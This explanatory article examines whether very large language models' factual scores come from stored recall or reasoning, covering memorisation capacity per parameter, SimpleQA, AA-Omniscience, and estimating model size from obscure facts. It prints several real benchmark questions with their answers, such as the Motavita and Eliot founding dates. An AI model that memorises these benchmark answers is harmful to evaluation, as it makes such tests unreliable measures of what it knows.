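# Size, factual recall and reasoning in very large language models, and how to tell them apart

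## What is the difference between recalling a fact and working out an answer?

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text and then produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When it answers a question correctly, it may have recalled an answer it learned in training, or it may have worked the answer out from other things it learned. The largest models do very well on tests that draw on knowledge, but it is often unclear how much of that success comes from recall and how much from reasoning.

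Suppose someone asks a model for the founding year of Motavita, a municipality in the Colombian department of Boyacá, and the model has no search engine or documents to consult. The answer is 1816. Intelligence doesn't help, because the model has to guess if it hasn't stored the date.

If someone asks how many times a clerk writes the digit 7 when numbering the pages of a ledger from 1 to 350, a model can work out the answer without having seen that ledger, or any other, in training. The digit appears 35 times in the units place and 30 times in the tens place, for a total of 65.

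A question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, the actress Ellen Terry, can involve both recall and calculation. The model can recall their birth years, 1817 and 1847, and subtract. But its training data may have included a biography that states the thirty-year gap, in which case it can simply recall the answer. Both routes give "30 years", so a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell which one the model took. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) prints both this question and the Motavita question, which are real test items.

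*Recall* is answering a question with a stored fact. *Inference* is using stored facts or rules to work out an answer that is not itself stored. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a model.) In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks by how much the model has to process the information it holds. Knowledge tasks require little or no processing, while reasoning tasks require the model to combine, calculate, compare or keep track of something that changes. The paper treats this as a continuum, since most tasks need both knowledge and reasoning.

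A test's label is a poor guide to whether its questions require recall or reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from the logical fallacies section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. Test-takers must name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, which is "appeal to ignorance". Somebody who had never heard the term could not deduce it, however good their logic, though they might well guess it from the four options.

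### Where the facts and the reasoning come from

A model's knowledge is stored in its *parameters*, the numbers it learns in training. Each parameter helps set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest model in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), an early study of stored facts, had about 11 billion.

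A model picks up most of its facts during *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. If the Motavita date appears in the corpus, predicting the corpus well includes predicting that date, so the model can learn it without anyone setting out to teach it. The model at the end of pretraining is called the *base model*.

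A fact counts as *encoded* when the model can complete it in a context like the one it learned it from. For example, given the opening of an encyclopedia entry on Motavita, the model supplies the founding date, 1816. Recall also requires the model to produce the fact when the question is put differently. A model that can name a person's mother may fail to name the child when given the mother, which researchers call the reversal curse. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing. The unclear cases are often *long-tail facts*, which appear in very few training documents, and Motavita's founding date is presumably one of them.

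*Reasoning training* comes later and uses reinforcement learning. Developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They let the model write out its steps and reward the attempts that reach a correct answer. The text the model learns to write before it answers is its *thinking*, which many researchers call a chain of thought.

Writing out steps helps a model because each token takes one pass through the network, and a pass goes through a fixed number of layers however hard the problem is. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which earlier results determine both the next step and when to stop, and a single pass is badly suited to that. A model that has written "35 in the units place" can read the line back and continue from there. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in an idealised case, a model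 that may write *t* steps can carry out any computation that a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, finishes in *t* steps.

Many models let the user turn thinking on or off. V4, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has three settings, from "Non-think" to "Think Max". If a model uses the same parameters in every setting, a difference in score between them cannot come from extra stored facts.

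Many of the largest models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which have two measures of size. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that a gating function in these models sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts", while the others stay idle. The model's *total parameters* therefore far outnumber its *active parameters*, the ones used for any given token. The larger version of V4, called Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. The smaller version, Flash, has about 285 billion and 13 billion. A fact can be stored in any of the total parameters, but the number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token gets.

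In a *closed-book* test, the model answers without search, documents or other tools. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* used the term for a test that gave the model only the questions, so the answers had to come from its parameters. The alternative is *retrieval*, looking facts up in outside documents while answering. Haas and colleagues found that models score almost perfectly on their fact questions when tools are on, so a test of this sort measures stored knowledge only when tools are off.

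Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *pass@k* is the share of questions for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 allows a single try. If each try at a question succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that gets a question right one time in twenty has a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in twenty tries. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 can mean that the model has stored the answer but seldom produces it. It can also mean luck, since a model that only guesses nineteenth-century years will eventually get a question right if the answer is 1816.

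### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that a very large model's scores on knowledge-heavy tests come from recalling stored facts, not from reasoning. A weaker version is that size determines how much a model can recall, while reasoning training changes how the model uses what it recalls.

A view close to the strong form dates from at least July 2024, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied to his blog. Karpathy argued that models are so large because their training wastefully makes them memorise the internet. He expected models to grow before they shrank, as large models rewrote the training data into a better form. Eventually, he thought, a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could be very capable by 2024 standards and only slightly worse at recalling facts about subjects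 such as chemistry. But Karpathy also wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, which makes a clean division difficult and is why he thought the models had to grow first.

Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, told the newsletter Big Technology that a model cannot learn to reason without knowledge to build on. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents pretraining and reasoning as separate but complementary ways to improve a model. GPT-4.5, which does not generate a chain of reasoning before it answers, beat the earlier GPT-4o on mathematics as well as on facts. That result fits poorly with a strict separation between the two, but OpenAI had also changed the data and the architecture, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

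The weak form has better support. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash, given a larger thinking budget, performs about as well as Pro on reasoning but still falls slightly behind on pure knowledge tasks, which the lab attributes to its smaller parameter count. Flash also falls behind on the most complex agent tasks, where a model acts over many steps, so size may improve more than knowledge. The weak form also doesn't imply that the two abilities are independent. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports experiments in which thinking improved answers to factual questions mainly by helping the model recall stored facts, and much less by breaking questions into parts.

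The difference matters to forecasters because the two abilities grow by different means. Storing more facts takes more parameters, and so more memory and chips, while reasoning can improve through later training and longer thinking in a model of the same size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models with more data and computing power. Forecasters who attribute a jump in a giant model's score to better reasoning may expect the gain to carry over to unsolved problems. If the jump came mostly from extra facts, they have little reason to expect that, and a search engine might have supplied the same facts for less money.

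### SimpleQA, the standard test of recall

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the usual closed-book test of facts, which consists of 4,326 short questions and was built at OpenAI. Hired trainers wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, so they could ask "which city" but not just "where". A second trainer then answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if the two answers matched. To make sure the question was hard, the writer also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again unless at least one was wrong. A typical question is whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). Wei and colleagues had a third trainer check a sample of 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% of the dataset was faulty,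 so small differences between scores near the top of the scale mean little.

A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply is *correct* if it names him and doesn't contradict that answer. It is *incorrect* if it names Virgil van Dijk or both men, even with heavy hedging. It is *not attempted* if it lacks the full answer but contains nothing that contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or advice to look the match up on the internet.

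The share of questions a model leaves unattempted affects how its score compares with others. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and left only 1.0% unattempted, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and left 35.0% unattempted. Wei and colleagues therefore also compute an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. The F-scores are closer, at 38.4 for GPT-4o and 35.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because some of the gap in the plain percentages came from GPT-4o's greater willingness to guess. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score still rewards some guessing, since a model that scores below 50% gains by answering whenever it is at least half sure. Deducting points for wrong answers would fix this. If each error loses nine points and each correct answer earns one, a model must be right on more than 90%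 of its attempts to finish above zero, and no model in their 2024 comparison was.

Later results from Haas and colleagues show the same thing. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of their questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 50.9%, but each model was right on about 54% of the questions it attempted. Claude Opus 4 attempted far fewer questions, so its 19.2% score doesn't show how many of the facts it held.

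Haas and colleagues made their version by cutting SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. The original was quite repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, including the one about Motavita, which they dropped. They also had a language model label the remaining questions, and it marked 3.7% as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps of information. That is about as close to pure recall as a broad test gets. The labels are a little unreliable, though. Haas and colleagues give finding the difference between two dates as an example of reasoning, but the Watts question is labelled as multi-step and not as reasoning.

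### Why one score cannot separate them

Most tests are further from pure recall than SimpleQA is. A science exam may require the model to remember a fact and then apply it over several steps, and the final mark combines the two abilities. Suppose every question on a test needs two facts and one piece of reasoning, and that these succeed or fail independently. A model that recalls each fact 80% of the time and gets the reasoning right 90% of the time will score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 58%. A model that recalls each fact 90% of the time but gets the reasoning right only 71% of the time will score about the same. Measuring the score more precisely would not reveal which model is better at reasoning and which is better at recall.

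Training data can also change what a question tests. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, lets a model recall an answer it was supposed to work out. Nwadike and colleagues describe a milder version. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next by something close to recall.

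Comparing a small model with a large one does not solve the problem, because larger models usually also get more data and better later training. Wang and colleagues, who tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks, warn that their comparisons cannot isolate the effect of size, because size in their sample varies together with architecture, training data and tuning.

The first SimpleQA results illustrate the limits of such a comparison. Among OpenAI's models of 2024, GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% right and o1-mini, a small model with reasoning training, got 8.1%. Their larger counterparts, GPT-4o and o1-preview, got 38.2% and 42.7%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) explains that smaller models typically have less world knowledge. The scores fit the weak form of the claim, since the larger models scored about 30 to 35 points higher than the small ones, while reasoning training added a few points at most.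 But OpenAI published these scores without parameter counts or details of the training data, so readers cannot work out how much of the gap came from the extra parameters and how much from other differences between the small and large models.

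## How many facts can a model of a given size hold?

The gap between OpenAI's small and large models suggests that models with more parameters hold more facts, but it doesn't show how many parameters each extra fact requires. To estimate that, we first need to know how much storage a single fact takes.

Suppose a Colombian municipality could have been founded in any of 500 equally likely years, and nothing else about it indicates which. Specifying the year takes log<sub>2</sub>(500), or about 9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a thousand such municipalities, there are 500<sup>1000</sup> possible lists of founding years. A model that can learn any of these lists needs at least that many distinct parameter settings, so its parameters must be able to hold at least about 9,000 bits.

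Reasoning can use patterns to reduce what a model has to store. If nearly all the towns in a province date from the same century, only 100 candidate years remain and each date takes 6.6 bits. The thirty-year age gap between Watts and Terry takes no extra storage once the model has both birth years. But whatever the patterns don't explain is arbitrary, and reasoning can't reduce the storage it needs. A model's size must therefore limit how many arbitrary facts it can hold, and researchers have measured roughly where that limit is.

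### Two bits per parameter

Real facts are awkward for this purpose, because nobody knows exactly how much information an encyclopedia contains or how often a model met each piece of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got round the problem by inventing people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, has a birthday on 2 October 1996, a degree in communications from MIT and a job at Meta. A program drew each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two genders. Multiplying these out and taking the logarithm gives 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. (The biographies also mention the city where the person works, but that follows from the employer and so adds nothing.)

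The program turned the details into short biographies, with 50 possible sentence templates for each detail. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people.

They measured what a model had learned through its *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. A model that has learned nothing about a person has a loss of 47.6 bits on that person's details, and a model that has learned them perfectly has a loss of zero. The difference is the number of bits it has stored. With *N* people, *N*<sub>0</sub> possible names, *S*<sub>0</sub> possible sets of details, *P* parameters and losses *L* in bits, the capacity per parameter is

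*R* = *N* × [(log<sub>2</sub> *N*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>name</sub>) + (log<sub>2</sub> *S*<sub>0</sub> − *L*<sub>details</sub>)] / *P*

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models reached 2 bits per parameter and none went above 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Models with much more capacity than the facts required learned nearly all of them. By Allen-Zhu and Li's rule of thumb, a model of about 290 million parameters should be able to hold the facts about 10 million people, which amount to about 516 million bits.

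These were facts the models could use. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions about half the people and then asked about the other half, and the models could answer most of what they had stored. (With only one fixed wording per person, models stored facts that questions could hardly bring out, a problem that a later section takes up.)

Models stored about 2 bits per parameter under good conditions, with 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Low-quality data reduced capacity far more. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. After 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model had stored about 20 times less about the people in them than it had without the junk. The shortfall was a factor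 of 3 after 300 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

Numerical precision also affects capacity. Developers often round a model's 16-bit parameters to fewer bits after training to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits caused no measurable loss, while rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that training at low precision from the start would work better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested this on models of up to 50 million parameters. With 4-bit parameters, their smallest model kept 89% of the capacity of a 16-bit one, but the 25-million-parameter model kept only 58%. With parameters restricted to three values, the same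 two models kept 36% and 9%.

The three-valued models learned many more facts early in training but then lost them, and a different training schedule nearly tripled what the 25-million-parameter model kept. Under the original schedule, that model stored about one eleventh as much as the 16-bit version, but its perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was only 1.6 times as high. So two models of the same size can have similar perplexity but hold very different numbers of facts.

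How many facts a mixture-of-experts model can hold seems to depend mostly on its total parameters rather than the fraction it uses for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li built one with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, and its capacity per total parameter was just 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small models under heavy rounding, also suggests that knowledge depends on stored rather than active parameters, though it included only two mixture-of-experts models. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the relevant count for facts is therefore much closer to the total of 1.6 trillion parameters than to the 49 billion active ones.

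### Separating memory from general skill

A model that completes "2<sup>100</sup> =" correctly may have memorised the number or may have multiplied. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to argue that producing a piece of training text doesn't prove a model memorised it. Their remedy is to compare the trained model with a *reference model*, which stands for what anyone could predict from general patterns. What the trained model has memorised about a text is the number of bits it saves beyond the reference:

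memorised bits = log<sub>2</sub> [max(*p*<sub>trained</sub>, *p*<sub>reference</sub>) / *p*<sub>reference</sub>]

If the reference model gives equal probability to 500 possible founding years and the trained model gives the true year a probability of one half, the trained model has memorised log<sub>2</sub>(250), or about 8 bits. Producing the value of 2<sup>100</sup> counts as almost no memorisation if the reference model can do the multiplication itself.

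To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits. As they enlarged the dataset, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

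They then switched to real web text and used a reference model trained on much more of it. Models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. After that, memorisation fell and the models got better at predicting new text, perhaps because they no longer had room to store each passage separately. Models trained on enough text completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

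Commercial models are far past that point. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text, so a fact such as a founding date has to compete for space.

The two studies' estimates differ by less than a factor of two, probably in part because they count different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit of a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts inside ordinary sentences, although a model also uses capacity on the sentences themselves. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied the random-sequence method to adapters, small sets of parameters that developers add to a finished model. It found a lower bound of 2.0 bits per parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For facts, 2 bits per parameter seems the better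 working figure.

### What a trillion parameters would hold

At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can store 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. If each fact takes 50 bits, the model has room for 40 billion facts. Fifty bits per fact is a generous allowance, since that was enough to store nearly everything about one of the invented people, but a real fact also has to include which town or person it concerns. The table shows how the number of facts changes with the conditions.

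| Condition | Bits per parameter | Capacity at a trillion parameters | Facts at 50 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion bits | 72 billion |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2 trillion bits | 40 billion |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 1 trillion bits | 20 billion |
| Biographies, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 0.7 trillion bits | 14 billion |
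| Biographies, 100 exposures, seven eighths junk | 0.05 | 0.05 trillion bits | 1 billion |

These are long extrapolations, because the largest model in the main biography experiments was about 2,000 times smaller. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate, from a count of 20.5 billion words, that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge. If the extrapolations hold, a trillion-parameter model could store that knowledge more than 140 times over, and even the total in the table's bottom row would be enough to store it three times.

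Larger collections might fill such a model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a huge database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. But answering trivia questions doesn't require all of Wikidata. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, could hold Wikipedia and the textbooks about 25 times over at 2 bits per parameter. It still got most questions about obscure subjects wrong, so a lack of space can't fully explain its errors.

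### How often the model saw the fact

Whether a model recalls a fact also depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM's accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. These counts overstate how often the training data answers each question, because only a third of the documents in a sample the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to do so.

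Models probably do worse on questions about rare things because they saw few relevant documents in training, rather than because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who were given the relevant text did best on the rare questions. They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly moved on questions that had had few, because the first model couldn't answer those either.

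On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy also rose with size across the BLOOM family, in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count (*R*² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. The estimate assumes that everything except size stays as it was for BLOOM in 2022. Developers have since changed much else, so the estimate is best read as a measure of how slowly accuracy improved with size alone.

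### Why accuracy can rise with the logarithm of size

A straight line against the logarithm of size means each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. A simple model of how often facts occur can produce this pattern.

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law known as Zipf's law, and the frequencies of facts in a training corpus seem to do the same. If we rank the facts from most to least common, we can model the fact at rank *k* as appearing *F*/*k*<sup>α</sup> times, where *F* is the number of times the most common fact appears. For example, if α = 1 and a corpus contains a billion distinct facts, the most common of which appears a billion times, then the rarest appears once.

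Now suppose a model recalls a fact if the fact appears at least *T* times in its training data. It will then recall every fact down to rank *K* = *F*/*T*. Suppose also that a model ten times larger needs a tenth as many repetitions. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 repetitions, it recalls the top million facts. A 10-billion-parameter model then needs 100 and recalls the top 10 million, and a 100-billion-parameter model needs 10 and recalls the top 100 million.

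The score depends on which facts the examiner asks about. If facts come up on the test in proportion to how often people write about them, the share of questions that fall within the top *K* of *M* facts is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) ≈ log *K* / log *M*

The three models score about 6/9, 7/9 and 8/9, or 67%, 78% and 89%. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the number of known facts by ten but adds only 11 percentage points, because few questions are about the new facts. In general, if the number of facts recalled grows as *P*<sup>*g*</sup>, accuracy is a constant plus (*g* / log *M*) × log *P*, so it rises in a straight line with log *P*.

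If an examiner instead picked facts at random from the whole list, the same three models would score 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The logarithmic growth in scores therefore comes partly from how people choose questions, and scores may rise much more steeply with model size on a test of very obscure facts than on a test of ordinary trivia.

When the exponent α is above 1, a growing model cuts its remaining errors by a steady proportion instead of gaining a steady number of points. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026), a mathematical study of a very simple language model, also finds that an exponent of 1 is a special case in which vocabulary size affects the scaling, much as *M* does here.

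*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a larger model would need fewer repetitions to recall a fact. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap and interfere. Random directions in a space of *n* dimensions overlap by about 1/√*n*, so a larger model, which has more dimensions, has less interference. If a fact's signal grows with its frequency, the model recalls the fact once it has been repeated often enough for the signal to exceed the interference. In the simplest version, where *n* grows in proportion to the parameter count and the signal in proportion to frequency, a model ten times larger needs about a third of the repetitions, which is a smaller drop than in the example above.

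Smith and colleagues tested the idea by asking models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields to very narrow ones, and checking whether the references existed. Across 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, an S-shaped curve based on the logarithms of model size and of the number of papers on the topic explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ten times as many parameters raised the quality score by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a topic with ten times as many papers scored about 0.08 higher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the fit doesn't prove the mechanism, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve. The models were also free to list any references on a topic, and presumably listed the ones they had stored best.

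### AA-Omniscience

The best current evidence on hard factual questions comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton). Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

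In October 2026 the company replaced this with version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped the questions that most models now get right and the 600 it had published, and added some new ones, for a total of 3,000. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Since the company selects questions for difficulty, a score of 50% doesn't mean a model holds half the facts in these fields.

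A grader marks each answer correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Three measures follow:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) compared open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public, and found that larger ones were generally more accurate, with Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 at the top. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of all, at 39%. Elon Musk had said that it had 3 trillion parameters, and the company thought this might explain its lead.

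The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way. It is the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong rather than partial answers or non-answers. That depends on how readily the model declines to answer, which developers can change through later training without adding any facts. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

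The latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page show the same split. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Fable's net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of only about 59%. For studying stored facts, accuracy is the right measure to use rather than the net score, though a model can raise its accuracy by guessing.

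The strongest models are still weak on obscure facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) also runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions that its makers split evenly into knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50%, respectively, on the knowledge half.

### More parameters or more data?

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments also show that larger models' higher scores on facts could owe much to their training data rather than their size. Showing a model of fixed size each fact ten times as often doubled the amount it could hold, as doubling its parameters would. When the training data included junk, going from 100 to 300 exposures per fact raised the amount stored almost sevenfold. A model trained on well-filtered data could therefore hold as many facts as a much larger one trained on poor data.

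Collecting more of the same text helps less. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that five times more data would usually bring only small gains. BLOOM gained about 30 points as the number of relevant documents rose a thousandfold, so at that rate a fivefold increase would add about 7. Text from other sources may not help much either, because facts covered badly in one of the large collections they examined were mostly covered badly in the others too.

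Comparing models within one family avoids much of the problem. All the BLOOM models were trained on the same text, yet the largest was more than four times as accurate as the smallest on questions about common subjects. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models reproduced more of their training text word for word, but that the pattern was more complicated across families. In Smith and colleagues' data, size and topic explained 74% to 94% of the variation within a family and 60% across families. Differences in training data probably account for part of that drop, so a gap of a few points between two labs' models is weak evidence of which one is larger.

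## Can a model's size be estimated from the facts it knows?

If a model's size limits how many facts it can hold, then a model that correctly answers enough obscure questions must have at least a certain number of parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders have tried to estimate them from the facts the models can recall. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, used a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who checked the work on the forum LessWrong got about 1.5 trillion, and Li has revised his own estimate to 4.7 trillion. The method does provide evidence about a model's size, but its estimates are much less precise than these figures suggest.

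### Seven tiers of obscurity

The test has 1,400 closed-book questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Models are asked for the capital of Norway in the first tier and the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third. In the fifth, they are asked when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and in the seventh, which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada).

Li drew 557 of the questions from Wikidata. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. GPT-5 wrote 401 more, but 318 of those ended up in the two easiest tiers, since a model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know. Li wrote the other 97 by hand or kept them from earlier versions of the test.

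Li wanted questions that can't be answered by reasoning, so Li removed any whose answer follows from a rule, such as the year ten years before some event, an item's place in an alphabetical list or the systematic name of a chemical. Li also removed questions about machine learning researchers, because their work is unusually common in training data.

Six reference models set the tiers. Four are versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.5, 7.6, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The other two are Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. For example, a question goes into the third tier if the 32-billion-parameter Qwen answers it and the 7.6-billion one doesn't. Questions that none of the six can answer make up the seventh tier. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually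 meant that the question was ambiguous.

In the current version of the test, a model's score is the average of its accuracies in the seven tiers. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero.

### How well recall tracks size

Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.159 × log<sub>10</sub>(*N*) + 0.242

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points, and the line explains 91% of the variation in scores (*R*² = 0.910). Li then left out each model in turn, refitted the line and used it to predict the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends about 3.2 times in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion means somewhere between about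 300 billion and 3.2 trillion.

The design of the test partly guarantees a straight line. The smallest reference model should answer the first tier and little else, for a score of about one seventh, while Kimi K2.5 should answer the first five tiers, for about five sevenths. Kimi K2.5 is 2,000 times larger, so the 57-point difference works out to about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. We therefore learn little from the slope about how knowledge grows with size. It is more informative that models from 19 developers, most of which played no part in setting the tiers, fall close to the same line.

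Not all open models fall close to the fitted line. Li left some out of the fit because they refused too many questions or because later training had damaged their recall. The prediction interval therefore describes open models that are largely free of these problems, and nobody outside the labs knows whether a given closed model is too.

Differences in training text also cause errors. Of the 600 questions in the three hardest tiers, 259 are about computer scientists, so a model trained heavily on computing papers and software documentation may look larger than it is. A subject's fame also doesn't reliably predict what models recall about it. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding or opening year only 47% of the time, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Two open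 models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, have about 360 billion parameters each but recall as much as the line predicts for a model with a trillion or more.

Li's data also suggest that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones, which agrees with the evidence from much smaller models in the previous section. Across 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters 41%. The LessWrong reviewers pointed out that part of this gap is an artefact, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a predictor that barely varies can't explain much. When they compared errors in predicted size instead, using the first version of the data, active parameters did only about 13% worse than total ones.

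### The Densing Law

Small models have improved quickly on many tests, and Xiao and colleagues proposed the Densing Law in 2024 to describe this trend. They defined a model's *capability density* as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same score. A 10-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to the law, the highest density among open models doubles about every three and a half months.

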